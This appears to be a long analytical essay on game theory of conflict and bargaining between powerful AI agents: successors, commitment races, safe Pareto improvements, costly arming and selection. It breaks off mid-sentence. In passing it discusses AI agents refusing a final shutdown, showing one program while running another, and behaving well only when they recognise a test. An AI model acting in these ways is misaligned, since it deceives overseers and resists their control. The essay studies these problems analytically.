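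Carrying out an agreement in small steps reduces the temptation to cheat. Suppose A and B have 100 ships each and take turns handing one ship to the successor, which defends whichever of them has kept the agreement. If an agent's chance of winning equals its share of all the ships, B has a one-half chance if it attacks at the start. After each has handed over 50, B has 50 ships against the 150 held by A and the successor, so its chance is one quarter. Near the end its chance is close to zero, so an agent that refuses the final shutdown gains very little. Handing over the first ship doesn't expose A, because the successor would use that ship to defend A if B attacked.

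A merger would solve the problem of preventive war if A and B could complete it before the balance of power shifts. The successor could give A's goals 1.7 and B's goals 0.3, because no separate B would be left to demand more next year. B's growth would also have to go to the successor; otherwise, B could rebuild its strength outside the agreement.

A and B also have to decide how the successor should weigh their goals. The economist John Harsanyi proposed maximising a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that fixed weights are inefficient if the parties have different beliefs about what the successor will observe. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's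 sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this rule, which works like a bet between them.

Critch shows that under every efficient policy, the robot multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has seen. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1.

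| What the robot does | Utility to Alice, Bob | Weighted sum at 0.5 and 0.5 | Weighted sum at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30, 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0, 30 | 15 | 3 |

Over time, the successor therefore gives more weight to the goals of whoever predicts its observations better. If Alice gives a probability of 0.6 to each thing that happens and Bob gives it 0.4, then after ten observations Alice's weight is about 58 times Bob's. Both could have agreed to this in advance, since each expected to be the better forecaster. Bob would presumably regret it later, but he would have no way to withdraw.

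Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If two very capable agents shared all their evidence and reached the same beliefs, the weights would stay fixed and Harsanyi's rule would be enough. Efficiency alone would allow a successor that served only Alice. Critch leaves open how to ensure that each party does at least as well as it would without a deal, and how to stop the parties from exaggerating what they could get alone or misreporting their beliefs.

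The original goals still conflict after a merger. Alice and Bob still want the same cake, but neither has to use resources to take it from the other. Their rivalry ends, provided the successor stays united, which raises the question of whether an agent can trust its own successors.

### Faked code, hidden reserves and unequal parties

Every scheme in which agents read each other's code fails if an agent can show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove a version of this. If each player could replace any program it submits with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes a different action, then the equilibria in which neither player randomises have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players defect.

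Tests help only if the program can't recognise them, since a program that can may behave well in every test and grab when it isn't being tested. Barasz and colleagues admit that the perfectly reliable exchange of source code is one of the most artificial parts of their model, and they don't claim to have shown that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice.

Agents may get some of the benefit of transparency without being able to read each other perfectly. Duclaux and colleagues ran prisoner's dilemma experiments with eight programs that had only partial information about their opponents. More information generally increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain, except in narrow ranges where the programs knew very little.

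Joint construction avoids part of the problem, because A and B can both watch the successor being built and neither has to trust code that the other wrote in private. But each still has to trust what the other says it owns. Suppose B has 120 ships, declares 100 and hides 20. A and B each hand over 100 ships, so the successor has 200. If B then attacks, its chance of winning is 20/220, or about 9%, which may not be worth the losses. A small hidden reserve is therefore a minor danger, and inspectors don't have to find everything. A hidden factory that can build copies of itself is much more dangerous, since it might start small and outgrow the successor. If each side suspects the other of having such a factory, each has a reason to keep one too.

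An agent may also be so strong that it has no use for an agreement. Goldstein excludes such agents, whom he compares to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power widens. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't protect weak agents either, since it guarantees each player only the lowest payoff the others can force on it. If A can take everything from B without loss, that payoff is zero for B.

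The ability to make binding promises might not make a powerful agent any gentler. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot to FairBot. PrudentBot shares with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it grabs from a program that shares unconditionally, because that program would share anyway. They defend this by pointing out that nobody feels obliged to repay a cold virus for not making them sicker. A powerful agent that reasoned this way would keep its agreements with agents whose behaviour depended on its own and take what it liked from the rest.

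The timing of an agreement therefore matters. In the example of preventive war, B gains by binding itself while A is still strong, because otherwise A attacks. If B were already overwhelmingly strong, it would have nothing to fear from A and no reason to give up 0.7 of the prize.

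## Incompatible demands over how to share

Even if A and B can prove how strong they are and can bind themselves to any promise, they still have to agree on how to share. In the first example of a bargaining range, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 was better for both sides than war, but A would like 0.75 and B would like A to have only 0.5. Perfect commitment lets them keep whatever agreement they reach, but it also lets each side bind itself to its favourite division before they have agreed on one.

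Suppose two sides are dividing 100 stars. Each side either binds itself to insist on 60 or stays ready to yield, without seeing the other's choice. If both insist, they fight a war that destroys all the stars.

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A insists** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Every outcome except the war is Pareto-efficient, so efficiency doesn't tell A and B which one to choose. Let *q* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will insist. Then

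- insisting is worth 60(1 − *q*) to A;
- yielding is worth 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q* = 50 − 10*q*.

Insisting is better than yielding if *q*, the chance that the other side insists, is below 0.2. If A and B each put that chance at 0.1, each expects 54 from insisting and 49 from yielding, so both insist and both get nothing. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that end up this way because each locks a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before it can check what the other has done.

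The game has two equilibria in which one side insists and the other yields, and each side prefers the one in which it insists. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each insists with probability 0.2, so they collide 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and each gets 48 on average. Powerful agents might fight more or less often than this, since their beliefs need not match the equilibrium. The collision rate also depends on the size of the demand. If each side could insist on 90 instead of 60, insisting would be the better choice whenever *q* was below 0.8, and in the mixed equilibrium they would collide 64% of the time.

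A and B could avoid the risk by tossing a coin to decide who gets 60. But each would do even better if it had committed itself before the other proposed the toss.

### Binding oneself first

If B learns that A has irrevocably bound itself to insist, B gets 40 by yielding and nothing by insisting, so it yields. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this gives agents a reason to bind themselves as early as they can. The argument concerns agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how they came to face their present choices. Such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to threats they believe.

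Being first in this race depends mainly on whether B learns of A's commitment before making its own, not on which of them commits earlier in time. If B can predict A, A's commitment may influence B before they meet. B can protect itself by refusing to find out what A has committed to. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay posted in April 2025, relied on this defence, proposing that a superintelligence avoid simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Within days the essay carried a notice that its argument had a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim was that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster. In the game above, the defence protects B from being bullied, but if A uses it too, both must again choose without knowing what the other will do.

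Thinking takes time, so an agent in a hurry may commit before it has thought enough. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or let it grow and pass the choice to the other player. Both would gain from letting the pot grow, but each would rather take the larger share one turn before the other does.

Very capable agents might see the danger of committing to incompatible demands, but they may have made their commitments when they were less capable. An arbitrarily powerful agent could therefore still be carrying out a threat that a much weaker predecessor judged to be wise. If an agent can escape its commitment once it becomes more powerful, other agents have less reason to believe the commitment in the first place.

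People seldom fight over such things. Kokotajlo considers whether the same might be true of machines, but argues that a machine can make a devastating commitment just by changing its own code, and may not expect to meet enough other powerful agents for its reputation to matter. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

### Why backing down may not pay

A could adopt a policy of insisting unless B has bound itself to insist, in which case A would yield. This avoids war with a stubborn B. But if B can read A's policy before choosing its own, B will bind itself to insist and take 60.

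Suppose A thinks there is a probability *r* that B will read A's policy and respond in its own interest, and that otherwise B will insist without looking. If A always insists, it gets 60 from a B that reads and nothing from one that doesn't, for an average of 60*r*. If A is flexible, it gets 40 either way. Always insisting is better when *r* is more than two thirds. If A and B both start with *r* at 0.9 and both insist without looking, they destroy the prize.

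If A is **updateless**, it won't change its mind on discovering that B had not looked. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best by its starting beliefs and follows it whatever it learns later. This has advantages, such as letting the agent make believable promises. But the policy is only as good as the starting beliefs, and two updateless agents can each start with a belief that makes stubbornness look wise. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so the pressure to commit early is also a pressure to become updateless early.

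Programs that can read each other have the same difficulty. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Each employer expects the other to submit a program that names its employer's best slot but gives way to any program that always names the same slot. The best response is a program that always names one's own best slot. Both employers submit such a program, so the assistants name different slots and the meeting doesn't take place.

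Tennenholtz's theorem shows that conditional programs can support an efficient agreement in equilibrium. But the employers are not in equilibrium, because each is wrong about what the other will submit. Each program reads the other only after both are final, which is too late to correct the mistake.

### Disagreeing about what is fair

If A and B both followed the same rule of fairness, they would not make incompatible demands. The game with 100 stars is symmetric, so every impartial rule treats the two sides alike and is satisfied by either an even split or a fair coin toss. But impartial rules can conflict with each other when the sides differ.

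*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two people choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

| Rule | What it recommends | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Make the total as large as possible | Bach | 4, 1 |
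| Do the best for whoever gets less | Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Make the product of the payoffs as large as possible | Toss a coin between them | 3, 1.5 |

If the first person follows the first rule and the second person follows the second, they go to different concerts and get nothing, even though neither is acting on a selfish principle. Fairness still excludes some demands. For example, no impartial rule would choose payoffs of 1 and 11 when 15 and 10 are available.

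More intelligence might not settle which rule to use, because each rule has a property that another lacks. The product rule gives the same answer whatever units each side uses to measure utility, but it can leave someone worse off when there is more to share. The largest-total rule requires A and B to compare their utilities. If there is one correct theory of fairness, capable agents might discover it, but they would also have to be willing to follow it.

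Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later the AGIs meet and go to war. Such a war could start over a small disagreement. Suppose AGIs A and B are dividing 100 stars, A values every star equally, and B's utility is the square root of the number it gets. The Nash solution gives A about 67 stars, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 62 and B about 38. If A insists on its Nash share and B on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, they demand about 105 stars in total.

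Stastny and colleagues tested this kind of disagreement by training small learning programs separately and then pairing them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple game of collecting coins, where only one outcome stands out as cooperative, the programs usually cooperated with partners they had never met. In a repeated version of the concert game and a lopsided coin game, they did somewhat worse even when both had learned the same rule of fairness, and much worse when they had learned different ones. Some programs in the coin game treated a partner's attempt at fairness as cheating and punished it.

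Programs did much better when they were modified to switch to another rule on their list if they noticed their partner following a different one. In the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two programs' lists had no rule in common. But a program that accepted two rules always ended up following its partner's preferred rule if the partner accepted no other. Stastny and colleagues conclude that agents face a trade-off between agreeing with more partners and being exploited by them. The programs were very simple and had full knowledge of each other's payoffs, so the experiment is little evidence of how often powerful agents would disagree. The trade-off applies more generally, because an agent known to accept less gives others a reason to offer it less.

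### Refusing often enough

Yudkowsky has proposed a less rigid rule than always refusing an unfair offer. The agent sometimes accepts, but refuses often enough that the other side gains nothing by making the offer. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, A thinks an even split is fair, and B demands 60. If A accepts with a probability just below 5/6 (50/60), B expects slightly less than the 50 it could have had by asking for a fair share. If B demands 90, A accepts with a probability just below 5/9.

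The rule keeps some of the value when the two sides honestly disagree. If B thinks that 60 is its fair share and keeps demanding it, B expects just under 50 stars and A about 33. They lose about 17 of the 100 stars on average, but would have lost all of them if neither had ever given way. The loss grows with the disagreement. If A thinks that it deserves 60 itself and B only 40, it will accept B's demand for 60 less than two thirds of the time, and they will lose about a third of the stars on average.

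If B knows A's rule, B gains nothing by demanding more than A thinks fair. But the rule can't deter B if B committed to its demand earlier, when it expected A to yield. A's refusals then punish B for a demand it can no longer change.

### Making disagreement less costly

Another approach does not change the demands but reduces the damage when they clash. A **safe Pareto improvement** is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent, if both armies accept the result instead of fighting a battle. More powerful agents could simulate the war and abide by the outcome.

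A and B could also avoid the war's losses by drawing lots, with each side as likely to win as it would be in the war. If they bargain as they would have without this option and draw lots only when bargaining fails, both gain without having to agree on what is fair.

A **surrogate goal** can do the same for threats. Suppose B might threaten to burn A's stars. A builds a successor that also minds if B paints a certain asteroid blue, and that gives in to threats to paint it exactly as often as to threats to burn stars. If painting is slightly easier for B, B will threaten to paint. B wins the same concessions as before, but when A refuses, B paints the asteroid instead of burning stars. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

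Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalized the general idea in 2021. In their model, people send delegates to play a game and can't assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. That leaves open whether an agent that can assign them would want to take part. It might fear that accepting a fallback would encourage the other side to demand more. A and B might also insist on different fallbacks, which would recreate the original problem.

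DiGiovanni and colleagues address both worries for programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the two defaults produce an inefficient outcome, each program lists other outcomes it would accept instead, and its list can depend on how the other program makes its list. If the lists overlap, the programs use an agreed method to pick an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise the default outcome stands.

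The theorem guarantees each side at least the lowest payoff it receives in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the game with 100 stars, the efficient outcomes give each side between 40 and 60, so the floor is 40 each. The programs reach it like this:

1. Both defaults insist on 60, which would give both sides nothing.
2. A adds to its list every outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A at least 40.
3. B adds every outcome that gives A exactly 40 and B at least 40.
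4. The only outcome that both have added gives each of them 40.

The result depends on assumptions about what each side believes. Each must be certain that its own willingness to use a fallback won't make the other bargain harder. Each must also be certain that if it adds outcomes like those in step 2 to its list, the other will either leave its own list unchanged or add some of the same outcomes. The reasoning is that A's additions offer B no more than B would get by conceding, so they give B no new reason to hold out. Under these assumptions, adding the outcomes never makes an agent expect to do worse. The theorem also assumes that agents add them when they expect to do equally well either way.

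If the floor applies, A and B get 80 stars' worth between them instead of nothing, but they still lose 20. They might leave 20 stars unused, or run a lottery with an 80% chance of an even split and a 20% chance of nothing. Sharing out the last 20 would give them 50 each, but if A were willing to fall back to that, B would have less to lose by insisting on 60, because it would get 60 if A yielded and 50 if A didn't.

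DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their assumptions can't guarantee more than the floor, even if the programs renegotiate many times and both sides must gain in every round. Suppose each side believes that the other will make larger and larger concessions until it has conceded almost everything. Its best plan is then to concede a tiny amount in each round. If both do this, they end barely above the floor, at perhaps 40.01 each. For any number of rounds and any margin above the floor, however small, some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions lead to this result. The proof doesn't show that powerful agents are likely to hold such beliefs.

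The floor can also be too low to help. If each side could demand all 100 stars, one efficient outcome would give everything to A and another would give everything to B. The floor would then be zero for both, the same as they would get from the war. The guarantee is most useful when war would leave an agent worse off than complete surrender.

### Whether a fallback encourages greed

A fallback can change what agents demand. Suppose A and B both know that they will now get 40 each if both insist. Insisting is then worth 60(1 − *q*) + 40*q* = 60 − 20*q* to A, while yielding is still worth 50 − 10*q*. Insisting is better unless A is certain that B will insist, in which case the two options are equally good. So both are likely to insist and get 40 each, less than the 48 they averaged in the mixed equilibrium without a fallback.

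The improvement is safe only if the demands stay fixed. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and considers two remedies. One is for an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. The other is for it to make the demands it would have made had it known the other side wouldn't take part. The first still allows the case just described, since an agent might demand 60 from everyone only because it expects most opponents to accept the fallback. The second would rule that case out, but an opponent would have to verify what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second remedy is necessary.

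The agenda also reports a flaw in the 2025 paper's procedure, which offers the fallback unconditionally to any program that renegotiates, so a program risks little by being more aggressive. Offering the fallback only if the other side does not renegotiate more aggressively looks like a straightforward repair, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed this formally. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may also hold when the two sides don't commit at the same time.

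*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines when safe Pareto improvements exist for agents whose commitments others can verify only afterwards. It gives efficient methods for deciding this in some games, but proves that for others the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large case. An agent with far more computing power could solve larger cases, though its own bargaining problems might also be larger.

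DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely, because early systems or their developers could rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a way to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. So how two very powerful agents share the stars may depend partly on rules that people wrote for much weaker systems.

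## The cost of staying armed under peace

Agents that always reach a settlement may still spend heavily on arming against each other. The bargaining range depends on how a war would go, so one agent can get a larger share by building weapons that it never fires. If the other does the same, they keep the peace but use up part of the prize. On this view, very able agents would avoid war but remain rivals.

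### Threats that nobody carries out

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to sides that can threaten each other. Each side first binds itself to a threat it will carry out if the talks fail. The two then use the Nash bargaining solution, measuring each side's gains from its fallback payoff, which is what it would get if both carried out their threats. If both value every star equally and can hand stars over freely, each gets its fallback payoff plus half of what an agreement adds.

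Say A and B are dividing 100 stars, and neither gets any if the talks fail. Without threats, they take 50 each. Now A builds a weapon that would do damage worth 30 stars to B and 10 to A. Failed talks would then leave A at −10 and B at −30, so an agreement is worth 140 stars more than failure, or 70 more for each. A ends up with 60 stars and B with 40, although A never uses the weapon.

If B builds the same weapon, both fall back to −40 and they again divide the stars evenly. But if each uses 4 stars to build its weapon, the payoffs are as follows:

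| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't build** | 50, 50 | 40, 56 |
| **A builds** | 56, 40 | 46, 46 |

Building is better by 6 stars whatever the other side does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Both build, and each loses 4 stars.

A's threat works only if B believes A would accept harm to itself to punish B. Nash's theory assumes that B believes this. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) argues that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and can make contracts. Agents that can submit binding programs would fit Nash's assumption better than people do. The ability to commit, which helps such agents avoid war, could therefore also give them more reason to prepare threats.

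### Arms that cancel out

Economists often model this kind of spending with Gordon Tullock's 1980 contest, in which two players, A and B, bid for a political favour. A spends *x*, B spends *y*, and A wins a prize worth *V* with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Both lose what they spend, whoever wins. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the fraction can also be A's share of a prize that the two divide. The model therefore covers agents that settle in proportion to their arms and never fight.

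A's payoff is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. To find how much each side spends:

1. An extra unit of spending raises A's expected winnings by *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)². A stops when this has fallen to 1, which is what the unit costs.
2. B stops when *Vx*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1.
3. Both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*. Each then becomes *V*/(4*x*) = 1, so *x* = *V*/4.

With 100 stars at stake, each side spends 25 on arms and gets half of the prize, which leaves it with 25. An even split without arms would give each side 50. A and B are therefore in a costly conflict, as defined, even if neither ever fires a shot.

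People in a laboratory come fairly close to this prediction. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, report an experiment by Millner and Pratt with an 8-dollar prize. The model predicts that each player will spend 2 dollars, and the average was 2.24. Together, the players spent 56% of the prize's value instead of the predicted half.

If both sides become better at making weapons by the same factor, even a million, their shares stay the same, just as equal growth left the odds of winning a war unchanged. Neither has any reason to change what it spends, so half the prize still goes on arms. This is the clearest formal version of the claim that conflict persists regardless of speed or power. Greater wealth doesn't reduce the fraction spent on arms either, since each side spends ten times as much when the prize is ten times larger.

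The result holds only if the two sides grow together. If only A's weapons become nine times as effective, each side spends 9 of the 100 stars on arms instead of 25. A gets 90 stars and has 81 left after arming, while B gets 10 and has 1 left. Together they waste 18 stars instead of 50, because neither can change the division much by spending more.

The figure of one half also depends on what the agents want. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (2022) finds that contestants spend less if they value the prize below its market price, and that it also matters how quickly extra winnings lose their value to them. This is a reason to expect less arming from agents that are easily satisfied, but not from agents that value each star as much as the last.

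### How much a small lead is worth

A small advantage in arms can be nearly decisive or hardly matter, depending on the contest. To allow for this, economists raise each side's spending to a power *r*, called the decisiveness of the contest, so that A's share is *x*ʳ/(*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ). When both spend the same amount, an extra unit is now worth *rV*/(4*x*). Each side therefore spends *rV*/4, as long as *r* is no more than 2.

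| *r* | Share for a side with 10% more arms | Each side spends, out of 100 | Each side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 52.4% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 50 | 0 |

At *r* = 2, the two sides together spend as much on arms as the whole prize is worth, even though a 10% lead in arms brings less than 55% of the prize.

If *r* is 3, each side spends 75 stars under the formula to win 50 on average. Either would do better to spend nothing, but then the other could cut its spending almost to zero, and the first would want to arm again. No fixed level of spending is stable, so the sides have to randomise. Baye and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the two sides together never spend more than the prize on average, however large *r* is. If they can vary their spending in very small steps and both use the same equilibrium strategy, they spend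 the whole prize on average. In Millner and Pratt's experiment with *r* = 3, players spent 84% of the prize, which Baye and colleagues consider consistent with their solution for a game with coarser steps.

Multiplying both sides' strength leaves spending unchanged in this model, so greater power can reduce spending only by changing *r* or what the agents want. Sensors that find every hiding place would raise *r*, as would weapons that let the larger force strike everywhere at once. Strong defences, long distances and luck would lower it. If two agents had holdings scattered over many stars, a slight lead might gain either of them very little, unless its weapons could reach every star before the other side noticed. It isn't obvious whether *r* would rise or fall as technology approaches its physical limits.

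### Living without arms

Under Tullock's formula, unarmed peace is impossible because if neither side has weapons, either can take the whole prize with a single gun. Hirshleifer thinks the formula suits an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and weapons keep their full effect. It fits less well where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, or the victor gets tired and distracted. An invader then has trouble finding everything worth taking, so a side that doesn't resist may still keep something.

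For such cases Hirshleifer uses the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio. A's share is 1/(1 + *e*^(*k*(*y* − *x*))), where *x* is A's spending, *y* is B's, and *k* measures how much a given lead matters. With a prize of 100 stars and *k* = 0.04, the first star that A spends on arms raises its share by about one percentage point, which is worth about one star. Neither side gains by arming, so both can stay unarmed without a treaty.

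Under the difference formula, unarmed peace can break down even when both sides' weapons improve equally. If they become ten times as effective, a given difference in spending matters ten times as much, *k* rises to 0.4, and the first star spent on arms gains nearly ten. A larger prize has the same effect. The formula therefore implies better prospects for weak agents than Tullock's does, but worse prospects for strong ones, unless better refuges offset their better weapons.

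One side may also give in completely. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, *k* is still 0.04, but the prize is worth 400 to A and 100 to B. A spends about 66 and B spends nothing. A gets 93% of the prize, and B accepts the other 7% because it would lose more than it gained by trying to match A.

The decisiveness of conflict, *r*, also affects whether two rivals can remain rivals. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) studies agents that divide their effort between production and fighting over resources, with no authority above them. This arrangement lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy or to formless disorder, which Hirshleifer calls "amorphy".

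A simple calculation shows why decisiveness matters. Suppose A starts with 60% of all income and B with 40%. Each spends the same fraction of its income on arms, and those arms determine how the two divide the next year's income.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share if *r* = 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| A's share if *r* = ½ | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |

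When *r* is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one, and B soon has almost nothing. When *r* is below 1, the two move back towards equality. Rivalry between equals can therefore be permanent only if the contest isn't too decisive, and they also waste less on arms in such a contest.

### When war is the better bargain

Fearon's argument that some settlement always beats war assumes that peace uses up no resources. Suppose that a group of stars yields 100 units a year for ten years, and that A and B split the yield evenly but each spend 25 units a year on arms. Each keeps 250. A war today would give the winner whatever survives and leave it with nobody to arm against. If the odds are even and the war destroys 300 of the 1,000 units, each side expects 350 from fighting. Both would rather fight than go on arming, although an unarmed split would give each 500.

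Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this "costly peace" and argues that some wars leave both sides better off than peace would have. Coe traces the Iraq War to the expense of arming. Peace can also be costly because one side imposes sanctions or extracts tribute, and Coe uses these to explain the American War of Independence and the civil conflicts in Iraq after the Gulf War. Coe built each model around a particular war, so the models' fit to those wars is better evidence that costly peace can lead to war than of how often it does.

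The idea of costly peace is compatible with the earlier explanations of conflict. Coe argues that war and arms races are partial substitutes, and that both result from private information or from promises the sides can't rely on. In this account, war happens when it would cause smaller losses than an arms race.

*Causes of War*, a lecture by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2005), shows how the cost of defence can determine whether a declining state fights a preventive war. In its example, war is worth 14 billion dollars to the state and peace is worth at most 13.5 billion, so the state is tempted to attack. It could instead invest in defences that halve its decline, which would make peace worth 16 billion minus the price of the defences. The state buys them and stays at peace if they cost less than 2 billion. At a price of 3 billion, peace would be worth only 13 billion, so the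 state attacks.

Slantchev gives China's entry into the Korean War as an example. If American forces had reached the Yalu River, China would have had to stay permanently ready for war while still recovering from its civil war. In Slantchev's account, Mao thought such a peace would be too expensive.

Agents with very long futures may have more reason to choose war over armed peace, because an arms race uses up resources every year, while a decisive war does so once. An agent that expects to own its stars for a billion years could save a lot of resources by eliminating a rival, if it could be sure that the rival wouldn't survive somewhere and rearm.

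Even cheap weapons don't guarantee peace, because each side also has to deter surprise attacks. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, treat war as a series of battles, and the sides can negotiate between them. As a simple case of their model, suppose each side loses one ship in every battle. A surprise attack has a 30% chance of destroying the other side, and if it succeeds, the attacker takes all the remaining ships.

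| Ships on each side | Ships A keeps in peace | Ships A expects after a surprise attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.8 |

If each side has five ships, A knows that a failed attack will leave both with four, and that they will then make peace. An attack therefore risks little, and the two fight. If each side has six, a failed attack would leave both with five and lead to another battle, and that prospect deters the first attack. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that two sides may be unable to deter each other because both are so eager to settle that neither can credibly threaten a long war. Fighting can solve this problem by destroying resources until a surprise attack is no longer worthwhile, but by then the sides may have lost more than the prize was worth.

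Agents that could bind themselves to fight a long war would escape this trap and might never have to fight one. They would still need enough ships to make the threat.

### Bargaining the weapons away

Even agents able enough to see that staying armed is wasteful may need inspection before they can safely agree to disarm. In Tullock's contest over 100 stars, disarming would raise each side's payoff from 25 to 50. But without inspection, either side could keep a small hidden stock of arms and win all 100 stars if the other disarmed.

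Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, after which both sides rearm and get 25 each. Cheating on complete disarmament is then worth almost 100(1 − *q*) + 25*q*, so honesty is the better choice only if *q* is more than about two thirds. Allowing each side to keep 5 stars' worth of arms makes the treaty easier to police. Honest sides now get 45 each. A cheat does best by building up to about 17, which brings it 60 if nobody notices, so inspectors need to catch only about 43% of cheats, and they have a larger build-up to look for. A sensible treaty could therefore let each side keep a small armed force, and the two would waste 10 stars instead of 50.

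Inspectors have to detect rearmament in time for the other side to respond. If one side can switch its factories to making weapons faster than the other can respond, inspectors have to watch the factories too. If the sides are machines, the same computers might design either medicines or missiles, so inspectors might have to watch nearly everything. They also mustn't expose weak points that would make an attack more attractive.

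Someone must also enforce the treaty. Slantchev notes that rebels who disarm in exchange for a share of power can no longer make the government honour the deal, and that an outside power may be able to guarantee their safety. Two agents with no third party above them would have to rely on their own commitment devices, and binding disarmament would then have to happen in steps small enough that neither is ever vulnerable to the other.

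Even an enforceable treaty may encourage some arming before the sides sign it. In a study of nuclear proliferation by Coe and Muhammet Bas, one state invests in weapons while the other sees its progress only imperfectly. A country may reject a deal to give up its programme because it expects a better one once the programme has advanced. Coe suggests that some states invest as much to get that deal as to get the weapons. Nash's point about threats applies here too, because if A will reward B for dismantling a weapon, B has a reason to build one. To avoid this, the two would have to agree on terms before either had much to dismantle, or settle on a division that didn't depend on what each had built.

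## Natural selection among powerful agents

The examples so far concerned how A and B would behave given fixed goals. When many agents copy themselves, some goals will also become more common than others. Suppose that most agents spend part of their income on art and their number grows by 5% each generation, while one agent in a million spends everything on copying itself, and the number of such agents grows by 10%. After about 300 generations, these agents outnumber all the others, without having persuaded or attacked anyone.

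Natural selection, as the biologist Richard Lewontin described it in 1970, happens whenever individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so machines could meet them too, and intelligence doesn't obviously exempt an agent from them. Selection is therefore one of the more promising arguments that conflict *must* persist. Even if nearly every powerful agent were willing to settle, agents that gained more by fighting would eventually replace them.

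Whether fighters do gain more is less clear, since fighting uses up resources that could have gone into copies.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists use the **Hawk–Dove game** to work out how much fighting natural selection will sustain. Animals of one species compete in random pairs for a prize worth 4 extra offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that reduces its offspring by 10. A dove makes a show of strength but runs away if attacked. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. Two doves average 2 each.

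| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A hawk gets** | −3 | 4 |
| **A dove gets** | 0 | 2 |

Each animal inherits its way of behaving and can't tell which kind it is about to meet. If a fraction *h* of the population are hawks, then

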